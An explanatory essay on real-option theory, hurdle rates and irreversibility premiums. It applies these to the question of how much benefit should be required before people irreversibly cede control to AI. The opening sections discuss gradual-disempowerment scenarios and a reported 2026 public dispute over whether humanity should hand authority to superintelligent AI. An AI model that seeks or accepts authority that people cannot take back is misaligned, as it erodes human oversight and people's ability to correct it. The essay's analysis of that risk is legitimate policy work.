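# Business hurdle rates as a yardstick for irreversible choices, including handing control to AI

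## The question and the basic ideas

How far should the expected gains exceed the expected losses before people irreversibly hand a class of decisions to AI systems? There is no accepted figure. But there is a large body of theory and evidence on the same kind of question in business investment, because firms regularly spend money they cannot recover on projects whose value they do not yet know.

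Many firms reject projects unless the expected return is well above their cost of raising money. In the economic theory of investment under uncertainty, this caution can be rational, because a project that a firm cannot undo may have to be worth twice its cost or more before investing is better than waiting. If figures like these measure the value of being able to reverse a decision, they might also give a first idea of how much extra benefit to require before handing control to AI.

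### Why the question has come up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. They say economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less and has less reason to represent them. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose out to rivals that cede substantial control to AI, and once firms expect machines to do a job, they have less reason to train people for it. The result could be an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human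 influence declines. If progress stalled, people might keep more chances to change course than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a related question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described views inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for the news site Axios. Some employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Supporters of this view compare the choice to adopting self-driving cars. In their view, if AI proves to be better than people at curing disease and averting disasters, keeping control in human hands would be unreasonable and perhaps morally wrong. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay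 with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also said that people should keep agency over the future.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. As Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He also objected that the coverage had blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The dispute was still going in December, when Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's own writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, make it reasonable to infer support for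 a handover.

If the self-driving argument is read as an investment rule, people should switch as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. That may well be right for cars, because people who dislike the result can go back to driving, at least while enough of them still know how. The rule is much less safe when nobody can go back, and in those cases it would help to require the benefit to be some multiple of the cost. For governing society, no multiple would be large enough under Amodei's stated position. In the reply that Castro reports, he says no gain in efficiency or security can justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to decide for themselves.

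Ceding control means giving AI systems authority over decisions so that people can no longer take it back, or can do so only with great difficulty. Using AI does not by itself cede control, and control can be ceded without putting an AI in charge of a whole society. A hospital that lets software read its scans but keeps its radiologists has only delegated a task. If a whole country lets software read its scans, closes its radiology training, and twenty years later has nobody able to check the software, it has ceded control over that task, even though no law forbids it to change its mind.

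### Returns, hurdles and irreversible choices

A firm raises money from lenders and shareholders, and the yearly return they require is the firm's cost of capital. Under the textbook method, the firm calculates a project's net present value, which is the value today of its expected future cash flows minus its cost, and accepts the project if the result is above zero. Money that arrives later counts for less because the firm could have earned a return on it in the meantime; at 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 now. For an ordinary project, with the spending first and the income later, the rule means accepting any project that returns more than the cost of capital.

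In practice firms choose their own cut-off. The hurdle rate is the lowest yearly return at which a firm will accept a project, and the wedge is the hurdle rate minus the cost of capital, in percentage points. A firm with a cost of capital of 8% and a hurdle rate of 12% has a wedge of four points. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, who collected such figures from companies' conference calls with financial analysts, put the average wedge at about three points. (Like many economists, they also call the hurdle rate the "discount rate".)

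The cost of capital is hard to determine because no market quotes it. In their earlier paper, *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023), Gormsen and Huber therefore distinguish the true cost in financial markets from the "perceived cost of capital", the firm's own estimate of the average after-tax cost of its debt and equity. They measure wedges from that estimate.

A choice is irreversible if nobody can recover its cost or undo its effects should it turn out badly. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. The plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, it is worth less to every possible buyer and the owner can recover little by selling it. Irreversibility comes in degrees. Trucks and office computers are useful in any industry, yet they resell for well below their purchase price. A firm that hires the wrong people can dismiss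 them, but it cannot recover what it spent on recruiting and training them.

### The widget factory

Pindyck's simplest example shows how the textbook rule fails when an investment is irreversible. A firm can build a factory for $800 but cannot recover the money. The factory starts at once and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, and the firm needs no extra return for risk because its investors can diversify that risk away.

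Should the firm build now? The expected price in every future year is $100, so the calculation runs:

100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … − 800 = 1,100 − 800 = $300

The net present value is positive, and by the textbook rule the firm builds.

Now let it wait a year and look at the price first. If widgets fall to $50, a factory will be worth $550, less than it costs, and the firm walks away. If they rise to $150, a factory will be worth $1,650, and the firm builds it for a gain of $850. Seen from today, that plan is worth:

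½ × 850/1.1 = $386

Waiting beats building by $86, even though building is profitable and the firm gives up a year of sales.

According to Pindyck, the textbook calculation leaves out the value of the option a firm gives up when it invests. An opportunity to invest resembles a call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up this option, which is worth $386. The full cost of building today is therefore $800 plus $386, or $1,186, but the factory is worth only $1,100. Hedging would not make building now the better choice, because a firm that locked in its revenue on a futures market would still have a project worth $300, compared with $386 for waiting.

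This result requires both irreversibility and the chance to wait. If a competitor were about to enter a market with room for only one factory, the firm might have to build today or never. It would then compare $300 with nothing and decide to build.

Building at once is better than waiting only if the factory costs less than $642. Each dollar cut from the cost adds a dollar to the value of building now but only about 45 cents to the value of waiting, because a firm that waits has only a 50% chance of building and would pay a year later. At the $642 threshold, the factory's $1,100 value is about 1.7 times its cost. This is the option multiple, the ratio of a project's value to its irreversible cost at which committing becomes better than waiting. The irreversibility premium is the extra benefit required above the cost, in this case $458. At the same multiple, the original $800 factory would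 have to be worth about $1,370 to justify building at once. Widgets would then have to sell for about $125 today, with next year's price still moving up or down by half.

### Two kinds of option value

Environmental economists had reached a similar result much earlier. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied the development of wild land whose value if left alone was not yet known. The same year, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The $300 calculation for the widget factory makes the same replacement when it sets the future price at $100.

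The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a planner could clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good yields 320 in total if it turns out to hold very valuable genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 in either case. A planner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 if the information is there and 140 if it is not. If waiting would not reveal whether the information is there, the planner gains nothing by delaying.

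Economists use two measures for this gain, with similar names. Quasi-option value, a concept from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the gain from information that arrives before an irreversible act, assuming the act is postponed. Real option value, which Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed from the theory of financial options, is the full value of being able to choose when to act, compared with having to choose between now and never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, took the two to be equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. They showed that real option value is the sum of quasi-option value and the value of postponement without any learning, which can be negative.

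The widget factory illustrates the difference between quasi-option value and real option value, as Traeger (2013) defines them in *What's the Option?*. Suppose a firm decides today to build next year, whatever the price does. It loses the first widget, worth $100, but saves about $73 by paying the $800 a year later, so delay without learning costs $27. A firm that checks the price before building also avoids a $250 loss half of the time, which is worth $114 today. This $114 is the quasi-option value. Subtracting the $27 cost of delay gives a real option value of $86 (the figures are rounded).

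Confusing quasi-option value with real option value leads to bad arguments for delay. Quasi-option value is positive whenever something learned in the meantime could change the decision, even if waiting is wrong, whereas real option value is positive only when waiting is right. If a few more years of testing would teach people a great deal about AI systems, that is a reason to expect a positive quasi-option value. Showing that society should wait also requires subtracting the benefits lost through delay, such as those of getting treatments to patients sooner.

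### Two yardsticks in different units

Business therefore offers two possible yardsticks for a handover to AI. One is the option multiple derived from theory, such as the widget factory's 1.7. The other is the wedge that firms apply when they choose projects. The multiple compares total value with total cost, while the wedge is measured in percentage points a year, so converting one into the other requires knowing when the benefits arrive.

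With a cost of capital of 10% and a wedge of three points, a project that pays the same sum every year forever must be worth 1.3 times its cost. A project that pays out everything after one year must be worth only about 1.03 times its cost. The conversion also works in reverse. At its threshold cost of $642, the widget factory returns about 18.5% a year, so a firm that followed Pindyck's rule perfectly would show a wedge of 8.5 points in a survey.

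The yardsticks also measure different things. A theoretical multiple isolates the value of waiting, because the model contains no other reason for caution, while a wedge reflects every reason a firm has for setting a high hurdle rate. Gormsen and Huber find larger wedges at firms that are riskier, have more market power or are short of finance. They also find that many firms raise their hurdle rates to make up for overhead costs omitted from their cash-flow forecasts. Converting the whole wedge into a multiple and calling the excess an irreversibility premium would wrongly attribute all these effects to irreversibility.

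The multiple is the more natural of the two measures for ceding control, because the question compares a benefit with a cost and political authority has no yearly rate of return. Applying the multiple still requires a figure for the cost. The firm knows before it decides that this figure is $800 for the factory, but no one has put a value on what people would permanently give up by handing control to AI.

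## Theory: why an irreversible project may need to be worth twice its cost

The widget factory's multiple of 1.7 comes from an example in which a single price change, one year from now, resolves all the uncertainty. Most projects keep gaining and losing value, so a firm that waits a year must then choose again between investing and waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should commit if a project's value keeps changing, and the idea that an irreversible project should be worth about twice its cost goes back to their article.

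An earlier working paper version with the same title, McDonald and Siegel (1982), opens with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, so McDonald and Siegel require its benefits to exceed its costs by an amount that their model calculates.

### The set-up

The project has a value V and a cost I. For a firm, V is what the market would pay for the project's future cash flows. For the canal, V is the present value of its future net benefits, and I includes both the cost of construction and the recreation that park visitors would lose. Nobody can recover I after investing. The right to invest never expires, and its holder knows the current value of V but not its future value.

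McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows a geometric Brownian motion, the process that standard option-pricing formulas use for share prices. In each short interval, V changes by a steady percentage, its expected growth, plus a random percentage that does not depend on the past. The volatility, σ, sets the size of the random part.

A project worth $100 today, with no expected growth and annual volatility of 20%, has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between $80 and $120 in a year. The equally likely range is $62 to $138 after four years and $22 to $165 after 25 years. A firm that waits learns the project's current value as time passes, but the following year's value is always just as hard to predict.

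Waiting also has a cost. Pindyck illustrates this with an apartment building, whose owner earns rent and gains from any rise in its price. Someone with only the right to buy the building at a fixed price gains from the price rise but collects no rent. The cost of waiting, δ, is this lost rent as a share of the building's value. It equals the return investors require minus the expected growth in value, so if they require 4% a year and expect no growth, δ is 4%.

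### A larger gain or an earlier one

In this model, the right to invest never expires, and the odds of any given percentage change in the project's value, V, stay the same over time. A firm whose project is worth $150 therefore has the same prospects whether the project reaches that value in two years or in twenty. This means the best policy is to choose one threshold, V*, and invest when V first reaches it.

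Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one. Suppose that a project costs $100 and is worth exactly $100 today, so that investing now would gain nothing. Investors require 4% a year, nobody expects growth, and volatility is 20%. Their formula gives these results for five possible thresholds:

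| Threshold | Gain on investing | Value today of $1 received at the threshold | Value today of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $20 | $0.69 | $13.90 |
| $150 | $50 | $0.44 | $22.20 |
| $200 | $100 | $0.25 | $25.00 |
| $300 | $200 | $0.11 | $22.20 |
| $400 | $300 | $0.06 | $18.80 |

The best threshold is $200, twice the cost. The dollar values in the third column fall quickly because they reflect both the time the project takes to reach the threshold and the chance that it never does. With no expected growth, a project worth $100 has only an even chance of ever being worth $200, so a firm that follows the best policy will never build in half of such cases.

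Dixit and his co-authors compare this to a monopolist setting a price. A higher price brings a larger margin on each sale but fewer sales, and the best markup depends on how quickly customers leave as the price rises. Here the threshold corresponds to the price, and the present value of a dollar received when the project reaches the threshold corresponds to sales volume. Raising the threshold by 1% lowers that present value by about β%, where β depends on the interest rate, the volatility and the cost of waiting. In the example β is 2. When β is low, the firm loses little by holding out for more, so the best threshold is high.

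### The formula

Pindyck reaches the same threshold by working out what the right to invest is worth at each value of V. Three conditions fix the answer:

- If V falls to zero it stays there, so the right to invest is then worthless.
- At the threshold, the right is worth exactly what the firm gains by using it, V* − I.
- At the threshold, one more dollar of project value adds one dollar to the value of the right, just as it adds one dollar to the gain from investing. If these two amounts differed, the firm could do better by moving the threshold.

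Economists call the second condition value matching and the third smooth pasting. With r as the risk-free interest rate, the solution is:

V*/I = β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

The left-hand side of the first line is the option multiple. When r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%, it is easy to compute by hand. The term (r − δ)/σ² is zero, and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04, or 2. This leaves:

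β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 1/2 + 3/2 = 2

V*/I = 2/(2 − 1) = 2

For a project that costs $100, the right to invest is then worth V²/400 dollars as long as V is below $200. At a project value of $150, investing would gain $50 but the right to invest is worth $56.25, so the firm should keep waiting even though it could make a 50% profit immediately. At $200, the gain from investing and the value of the right are both $100. The irreversibility premium is therefore $100, the same as the project's cost.

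### Volatility and the cost of waiting

The factor of two depends heavily on the inputs. With the interest rate at 4% throughout, the formula gives:

| Volatility σ | Cost of waiting δ | β | Option multiple V*/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.19 | 6.37 |

Higher volatility raises the multiple because a firm that waits gains more from a large rise in value than from a small one, while a large fall hurts it no more than a small one. This holds even if the firm is indifferent to risk.

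Higher volatility therefore makes the right to invest more valuable while making firms slower to use it. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell but seemed harder to predict. Pindyck thinks this effect of volatility helps explain why oil companies at the time paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land but spent less on developing it.

A higher cost of waiting, δ, lowers the multiple. As δ becomes very large, the choice becomes investing now or never, and the multiple falls to 1, which is the textbook rule. The multiple rises without limit as δ approaches zero, because when δ is zero, the expression under the square root equals (r/σ² + 1/2)², so β is exactly 1 and the denominator of β/(β − 1) is zero.

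A firm that loses nothing by waiting should never invest, however profitable the project looks. Such a project pays no income, so all of its return comes as growth in its value, and a firm that holds the right to invest gets that growth without spending anything. Meanwhile, the money set aside for the project earns interest. The same result holds in the stock market, where it is never worth exercising a call option early on a share that pays no dividend.

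The rows with a low δ matter most for large public choices. For ceding control to AI, δ would be the share of the total benefit that people lose with each year they wait. If the benefits would last for centuries and waiting a year would lose only a small part of them, δ is small. The multiple is then high and very sensitive to the estimate of δ, falling from 6.4 to 3.4 as δ rises from 1% to 2% a year.

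At low δ, part of the multiple would remain even without uncertainty. If volatility is zero and δ is below the interest rate, the formula reduces to r/δ. With an interest rate of 4% and a δ of 2%, a firm that knew the future perfectly would still wait until the project was worth twice its cost, because the project's value grows while the present value of the payment falls. Mensink and Requate separated this value of postponement without learning from quasi-option value. Uncertainty accounts only for the rise from 2 to 3.41. When r and δ are equal, as in the base case, postponement without learning has no value and the whole premium comes from uncertainty.

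A higher interest rate can raise or lower the multiple, depending on what is held fixed. Pindyck shows that it raises the multiple if δ is fixed, while McDonald and Siegel show that it lowers the multiple if the project's growth is fixed. If the rate in the base case doubles to 8% and δ stays at 4%, the multiple rises from 2 to 2.78. If growth stays at zero instead, δ must rise to 8% along with the interest rate, and the multiple falls to 1.64.

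### What McDonald and Siegel claimed for the factor of two

According to the abstract of the 1986 article, a firm facing "reasonable parameter values" should hold off investing until a project's benefits are double its costs. The working paper was slightly more guarded, calling the values "surprisingly reasonable" and saying only that such a long wait may be optimal. McDonald and Siegel based both statements on simulations, in which they put assumed growth rates, interest rates and volatilities into their formula.

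The working paper also gives a rule of thumb that the multiple is exactly 2 when nobody expects growth and the variance of yearly changes in value (the square of the volatility) equals the interest rate. Its example uses an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02, which is a volatility of about 14%. To check whether this was realistic, McDonald and Siegel noted that the yearly return on the stock market had a standard deviation of about 20%. At that volatility, with no growth, their multiple is 2.62 if the interest rate is 2% and 1.86 if it is 5%.

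Their results range from 1.04 to 26.9. The lowest is for a fairly steady project expected to lose a quarter of its value each year, and the highest is for a project with no expected growth and a volatility of 100%. The working paper does not measure the volatility of any actual project or test whether firms wait until their projects are worth twice what they cost. The factor of two therefore illustrates how large the premium can be under ordinary-looking assumptions, and a multiple of 1.5 or 3 would be just as easy to defend. Pindyck, for instance, considers volatilities of 20% and 30% conservative for many projects, and a volatility of 30% gives a multiple of 2.76 in the base case.

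The model also assumes that the firm knows the growth rate and volatility of V exactly, even though it cannot foresee V itself. Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, relax this assumption by letting the growth rate of profits be unknown, so the firm has to infer it from the profits it observes. They show that the firm should still invest once profits pass a threshold, but the threshold now depends on the firm's current beliefs about growth. No single multiple is right for the whole wait, and two firms looking at the same profits could reasonably make different choices.

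### From multiples to hurdle rates

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, started from the observation that firms do not invest as soon as the price of their product rises above its long-run average cost. They wait until it is well above. Dixit argued that the value of waiting could explain this, and showed how to express the best threshold as a hurdle rate. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, uses a similar formula:

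hurdle rate = growth rate + (discount rate − growth rate) × V*/I

The formula follows from the value and return of a project whose cash flow grows at a constant rate forever. The project's value is its current yearly cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, where the discount rate is the project's cost of capital. Its yearly return is that cash flow divided by the project's cost, plus the growth rate. Setting the value equal to V* and solving for the return gives the hurdle rate.

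McDonald calculates hurdle rates for a range of projects, assuming a risk-free interest rate of 8%. A project with a discount rate of 8%, no growth and a volatility of 30% has a multiple of 2.08, so its hurdle rate should be 8% × 2.08, or 16.7%. The wedge of 8.7 points is almost three times the average wedge that Gormsen and Huber found among firms. At a volatility of 20% the hurdle rate would be 13.1%, and at 40% it would be 20.9%.

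The same multiple can correspond to different hurdle rates. In the base case, with a discount rate of 4% and no growth, a multiple of 2 means a hurdle rate of 8%. McDonald's project with a discount rate of 12%, no growth and a volatility of 40% also has a multiple of 2, but its hurdle rate is 24%.

Growth in cash flows makes it even harder to infer the multiple from a hurdle rate. If the cash flow in the 16.7% example shrinks by 3% a year, the multiple is 1.71 and the hurdle rate is 15.8%. If it grows by 3% a year, the multiple is 2.96 and the hurdle rate is 17.8%. The second multiple is more than 70% higher than the first, but the hurdle rate is only two percentage points higher. A researcher who knows that a firm demands about 17% therefore cannot tell what multiple the firm is applying without also knowing how fast it expects its cash flows to grow.

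McDonald mainly asked how much a firm loses by using the wrong rule, and found that it often loses very little. For the project with an optimal multiple of 2 and hurdle rate of 24%, a firm that invests at any multiple between 1.52 and 2.92 keeps at least 90% of the value of the right to invest, measured when the project just breaks even. A firm that used a 20% hurdle rate would invest at a multiple of 1.67 and keep 96% of that value.

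A firm that invests in this project as soon as it breaks even loses the whole value of waiting, but a firm that waits until it is worth three times its cost still keeps 89% of that value. McDonald concludes that it is usually better to wait too long than to invest too soon. He adds that there would be less room for error if cash flows tended to return to a long-run level instead of wandering freely.

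This could explain how managers who have never seen the formula come close to following it. They may copy whatever hurdle rates seem to work, and a wide range of rates works fairly well. A rough multiple is therefore still useful when nobody can estimate the inputs precisely, as long as the model fits the decision.

### Traded assets and the discount rate

Economists solve the model in two ways, and the difference matters for choices that have no market price. The option-pricing method combines the right to invest with a bet against an asset whose price moves exactly in step with V. When V rises, the right gains value and the bet loses the same amount, so the combination carries no risk. It must therefore earn the risk-free interest rate, or traders could make a risk-free profit. This condition determines the value of the right and the threshold, without any assumption about investors' risk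 tolerance or discount rate.

The method works only if such an asset exists, or if traders can build one from other assets. Pindyck expects this condition, which economists call spanning, to hold for most commodities, but perhaps not for a new product unrelated to any existing one. Borison (2003) was more sceptical, objecting in *Real Options Analysis* that leading advocates of the method had given no argument or evidence that a matching portfolio exists for a typical corporate investment.

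Borison illustrates the difficulty with a firm considering buying an undeveloped gas field in the western United States. The closest match on the stock market is Newfield, a gas producer with twelve times the field's reserves. The method therefore values the field at a twelfth of Newfield, or $157 million, and assumes the field's value is as volatile as Newfield's shares. But Newfield's value does not depend on how much gas is in that field. For a textile mill, the match could be actively misleading, because a mill may lose value when its competitors' shares go up.

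The alternative is dynamic programming, which needs no traded asset. It compares investing now with waiting, as in the widget example. The formula is the same except that a discount rate replaces the risk-free interest rate. Pindyck points out that without spanning, no theory determines the correct discount rate unless the analyst makes restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' preferences.

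The required multiple depends heavily on the discount rate. For a project with no expected growth and a volatility of 20%, dynamic programming gives a multiple of 3.73 at a discount rate of 1%, 2 at 4%, and 1.64 at 8%.

McDonald and Siegel took their own discount rate from the capital asset pricing model, in which the return investors require from an asset depends on how closely it moves with the market. This avoids the need for a perfect match, although Pindyck holds that the model would itself fail without spanning. This approach is harder to apply to the Everglades canal. McDonald and Siegel acknowledge that a government cannot simply sell a claim on the canal's net benefits, so V for the canal is the analysts' best guess at the gain in social welfare. Ceding control to AI presents a similar problem, because no share price tracks what it would be worth. Anyone who used the formula would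 have to choose a discount rate, and that choice alone could move the multiple from below 2 to nearly 4.

Henderson (2004), in *Valuing Real Options without a Perfect Spanning Asset*, finds that a risk-averse firm that can hedge only part of its risk has a lower threshold for investing than in the standard models. Waiting still has some value, even when no traded asset is related to the project. In *Getting real with real options* (2006), which uses a similar approach, the threshold falls to the break-even point as risk aversion increases without limit.

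The result depends on investment ending the firm's risk. In Henderson's model, the firm exchanges a right of uncertain value for a known sum, V − I. A government that builds a canal still bears the risk of what the canal will be worth, so a stronger dislike of risk may well be a reason for it to wait longer.

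## Theory: what makes the required multiple smaller or larger

The multiple of 2 applies to a firm that can wait as long as it likes, recovers nothing if the project fails, and knows the odds. Few real decisions meet all three conditions, so the calculations below change one assumption at a time to show which matter most. Unless stated otherwise, they start from the base case, with an interest rate of 4%, a cost of waiting of 4%, and a volatility of 20%.

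### Losing the opportunity to a rival

Preemption is the loss of an opportunity because a rival acts first. The simplest way to model it is to give the opportunity a fixed yearly chance λ of disappearing, whatever the firm does. McDonald explains that the usual formula still works if λ is added to both r and δ. A λ of 20%, or one loss every five years on average, raises both from 4% to 24%:

β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2 × 0.24/0.04) = 1/2 + 3.5 = 4

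V*/I = 4/(4 − 1) = 1.33

The irreversibility premium on a $100 project falls from $100 to $33. The effect is even larger when waiting would otherwise cost very little:

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity, λ | Multiple if δ is 4% | Multiple if δ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 6.37 |
| 1% | 1.86 | 3.85 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 2.13 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.25 |

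In the right-hand column, a 1% yearly chance of preemption removes almost half of the premium. A low cost of waiting therefore leads to very high multiples only if the opportunity is nearly certain to still be there decades from now.

However large λ becomes, the multiple never falls below 1. The threat of a rival can justify accepting a smaller profit, but not a project worth less than its cost. This assumes that a firm that loses the opportunity ends up with nothing. If the rival's success would also harm the firm, as could happen in a race between AI developers, the firm might sensibly accept a loss to invest first.

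*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of models that combine option theory with game theory, treats competitive entry that a firm can foresee as a higher cost of waiting, and entry at a random moment as a sudden loss. Foreseeable entry has the larger effect. Adding 20 percentage points to δ alone cuts the multiple to 1.10, while a λ of 20% cuts it to 1.33. This is because a firm that loses an opportunity also avoids paying for it, whereas a higher δ means losing part of the project's whole value every year. Neither method explains why rivals enter when they do.

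### When competition removes the value of waiting

Grenadier (2002) addressed this with a model in which every firm chooses its own investments. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) describes the model's firms as selling the same product and able to add any amount of capacity at any time. New capacity lowers the market price, but each firm cares only about the effect on its own sales. A firm with a small market share therefore has less reason to hold back from investing.

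In Novy-Marx's version of the formula, a firm expands when new capacity that costs one dollar is worth 1/(1 − γs) dollars, where s is the firm's market share and γ is the percentage by which the price falls when the industry's output rises by 1%. If γ is 0.5, a monopolist waits until new capacity is worth twice its cost. With two equal firms the multiple is 1.33, and with ten it is 1.05.

Even under strong competition, firms wait for high prices before they invest. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, derives the price at which new capacity just breaks even under intense competition, and that price still contains the factor β/(β − 1). In the base case with no growth, firms would wait until a $100 factory brought in $8 a year, just as a firm with no rivals does in the standard model. At that point the factory is worth exactly the $100 it costs, because new entrants will prevent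 the price from rising further but nothing prevents it from falling. If the manager could expect income to stay at $8 on average, the factory would be worth $200.

If managers forecast cash flows without allowing for future entry by competitors, they need a high hurdle rate just to break even. High hurdle rates can therefore exist in an industry where waiting has no value.

How much competition reduces the value of waiting depends on how rivals respond to each other. In Grenadier's model, each firm commits to an investment plan and sticks to it even if a rival departs from its own. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that any firm could profit by investing slightly earlier than planned and taking its rivals' opportunities. They found an equilibrium in which firms react to each other, the option to delay is worth nothing,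 and everyone follows the textbook rule.

Steg calls this outcome a "preemption trap" and shows that firms can avoid it. In Steg's other equilibria, if the larger firm expands more than planned, both firms make their next investments at a lower price. Adding extra capacity therefore brings forward more competition and reduces the larger firm's future profits. As a result, both firms can credibly hold back and keep some of the value of waiting. The model allows a range of such outcomes, so it does not give a single multiple for a given number of competitors.

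Differences between firms also protect the value of waiting. *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Novy-Marx, 2003) gives the example of city land. Many owners compete, yet some keep land vacant when they could build on it at a profit. The owner of an empty lot who is considering a thirty-storey office tower faces little competition from the owner of the fifteen-storey apartment block next door, who would first have to demolish a building that earns rent.

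In this model, firms may wait even longer than the standard theory recommends. An industry can add capacity quickly when demand rises but cannot remove it when demand falls, so prices can fall further than they can rise. The published version of the article, Novy-Marx (2007), concludes that competition does not reduce the premium when both models are matched to observable data.

Rivalry can also lengthen the wait when there are only two firms. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes two types of equilibrium between two firms that could invest in competing research projects. In the first, the fear of preemption reduces the value of waiting, and one firm invests before the other. In the second, both firms invest later than a single firm would. Competition lowers the multiple most reliably when rivals are alike and could take exactly the same opportunity,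 so the mere existence of competitors is weak evidence that a firm should hurry.

### Recovering part of the cost

McDonald finds that being able to recover half its cost hardly changes a firm's threshold for investing, because a firm that waits for a high multiple is unlikely to need the money back.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, worked out the whole range from no recovery to full recovery. Their firm can close a project at any time and recover a fixed share of its cost, then reopen it later by paying the full cost again. Their equations give these multiples in the base case:

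| Share of cost the firm can recover | Option multiple |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.89 |
| 75% | 1.72 |
| 90% | 1.52 |
| 95% | 1.40 |
| 99% | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

If a project costs $100 and the firm can recover $50 by closing it, the firm invests when the project is worth $189. It closes the project only if the value falls to about $28, because above that level it does better to keep going in case the value recovers. A fall of 85% may take decades or never happen, so the option to close adds only about $3.60 to the project's value on the day the firm invests.

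The multiple drops quickly only when the firm can recover almost all of its cost. If closing and reopening cost nothing, the firm can respond to every small change in conditions and has no reason to wait. Even a small loss on each switch makes it wait for larger changes. In Davis and Cairns's numerical example, losing 2% of the cost raises the price at which the firm opens from $0.010 to $0.012, roughly half the effect of losing all of it.

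They cite estimates that firms can recover 87% of the original cost of their capital in US manufacturing but only 28% in aerospace. In the base case, these recovery rates imply required multiples of 1.57 and 1.97. So the theory also applies to choices that are only partly irreversible. If people could take back control from AI systems at a loss of a tenth of the original cost, the required multiple would still be about 1.5.

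Partial recovery affects the decision to exit much more than the decision to invest. If the firm can recover 90% of the cost, it closes the project when the project's value falls to $62, instead of waiting until it falls to $28. Being able to exit therefore limits the damage from a bad choice far more than it lowers the hurdle for making that choice.

### Temporary shocks

The standard model treats every change in value as permanent. Many prices instead tend to return to a normal level, a pattern called mean reversion. Pindyck suggests that the price of a commodity such as copper may drift back towards its long-run cost of production.

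Suppose that the widget price still changes to $150 or $50 next year but returns to $100 the year after. Building the factory now is still worth $300, but waiting is worth only $273, because the firm would build whether the price rose or fell and would only have lost a year. The multiple falls from 1.71 to 1.04. If the price instead closes half of its gap from $100 each year, the multiple is 1.07, and if it closes a tenth, the multiple is 1.26.

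In all these cases, the price is equally volatile in the first year, so analysts who measure volatility over a single year and assume the changes last will overstate the multiple. McDonald makes the same point about hurdle rates, warning that a firm that ignores mean reversion can wait far too long.

### Construction time and early stages

A project that takes years to complete usually needs a higher threshold. Suppose a $100 project takes five years to build and the firm pays at the start. The firm misses five years of income at 4% a year, so a similar finished project would have to be worth $244 before construction made sense. The present value of what the firm will actually receive would then be $200, so the multiple on that basis is still 2.

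Pindyck and Saman Majd studied a firm that spends gradually and can stop and restart construction at no cost. Pindyck reports that the threshold is higher when construction takes longer, partly because the firm is less certain what the project will be worth on completion.

Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that greater uncertainty may speed up investment when construction is slow. A firm that waits for good news before building cannot profit from it until years later, so higher volatility also raises the cost of waiting. Bad news does less harm if the firm can abandon the project before finishing it.

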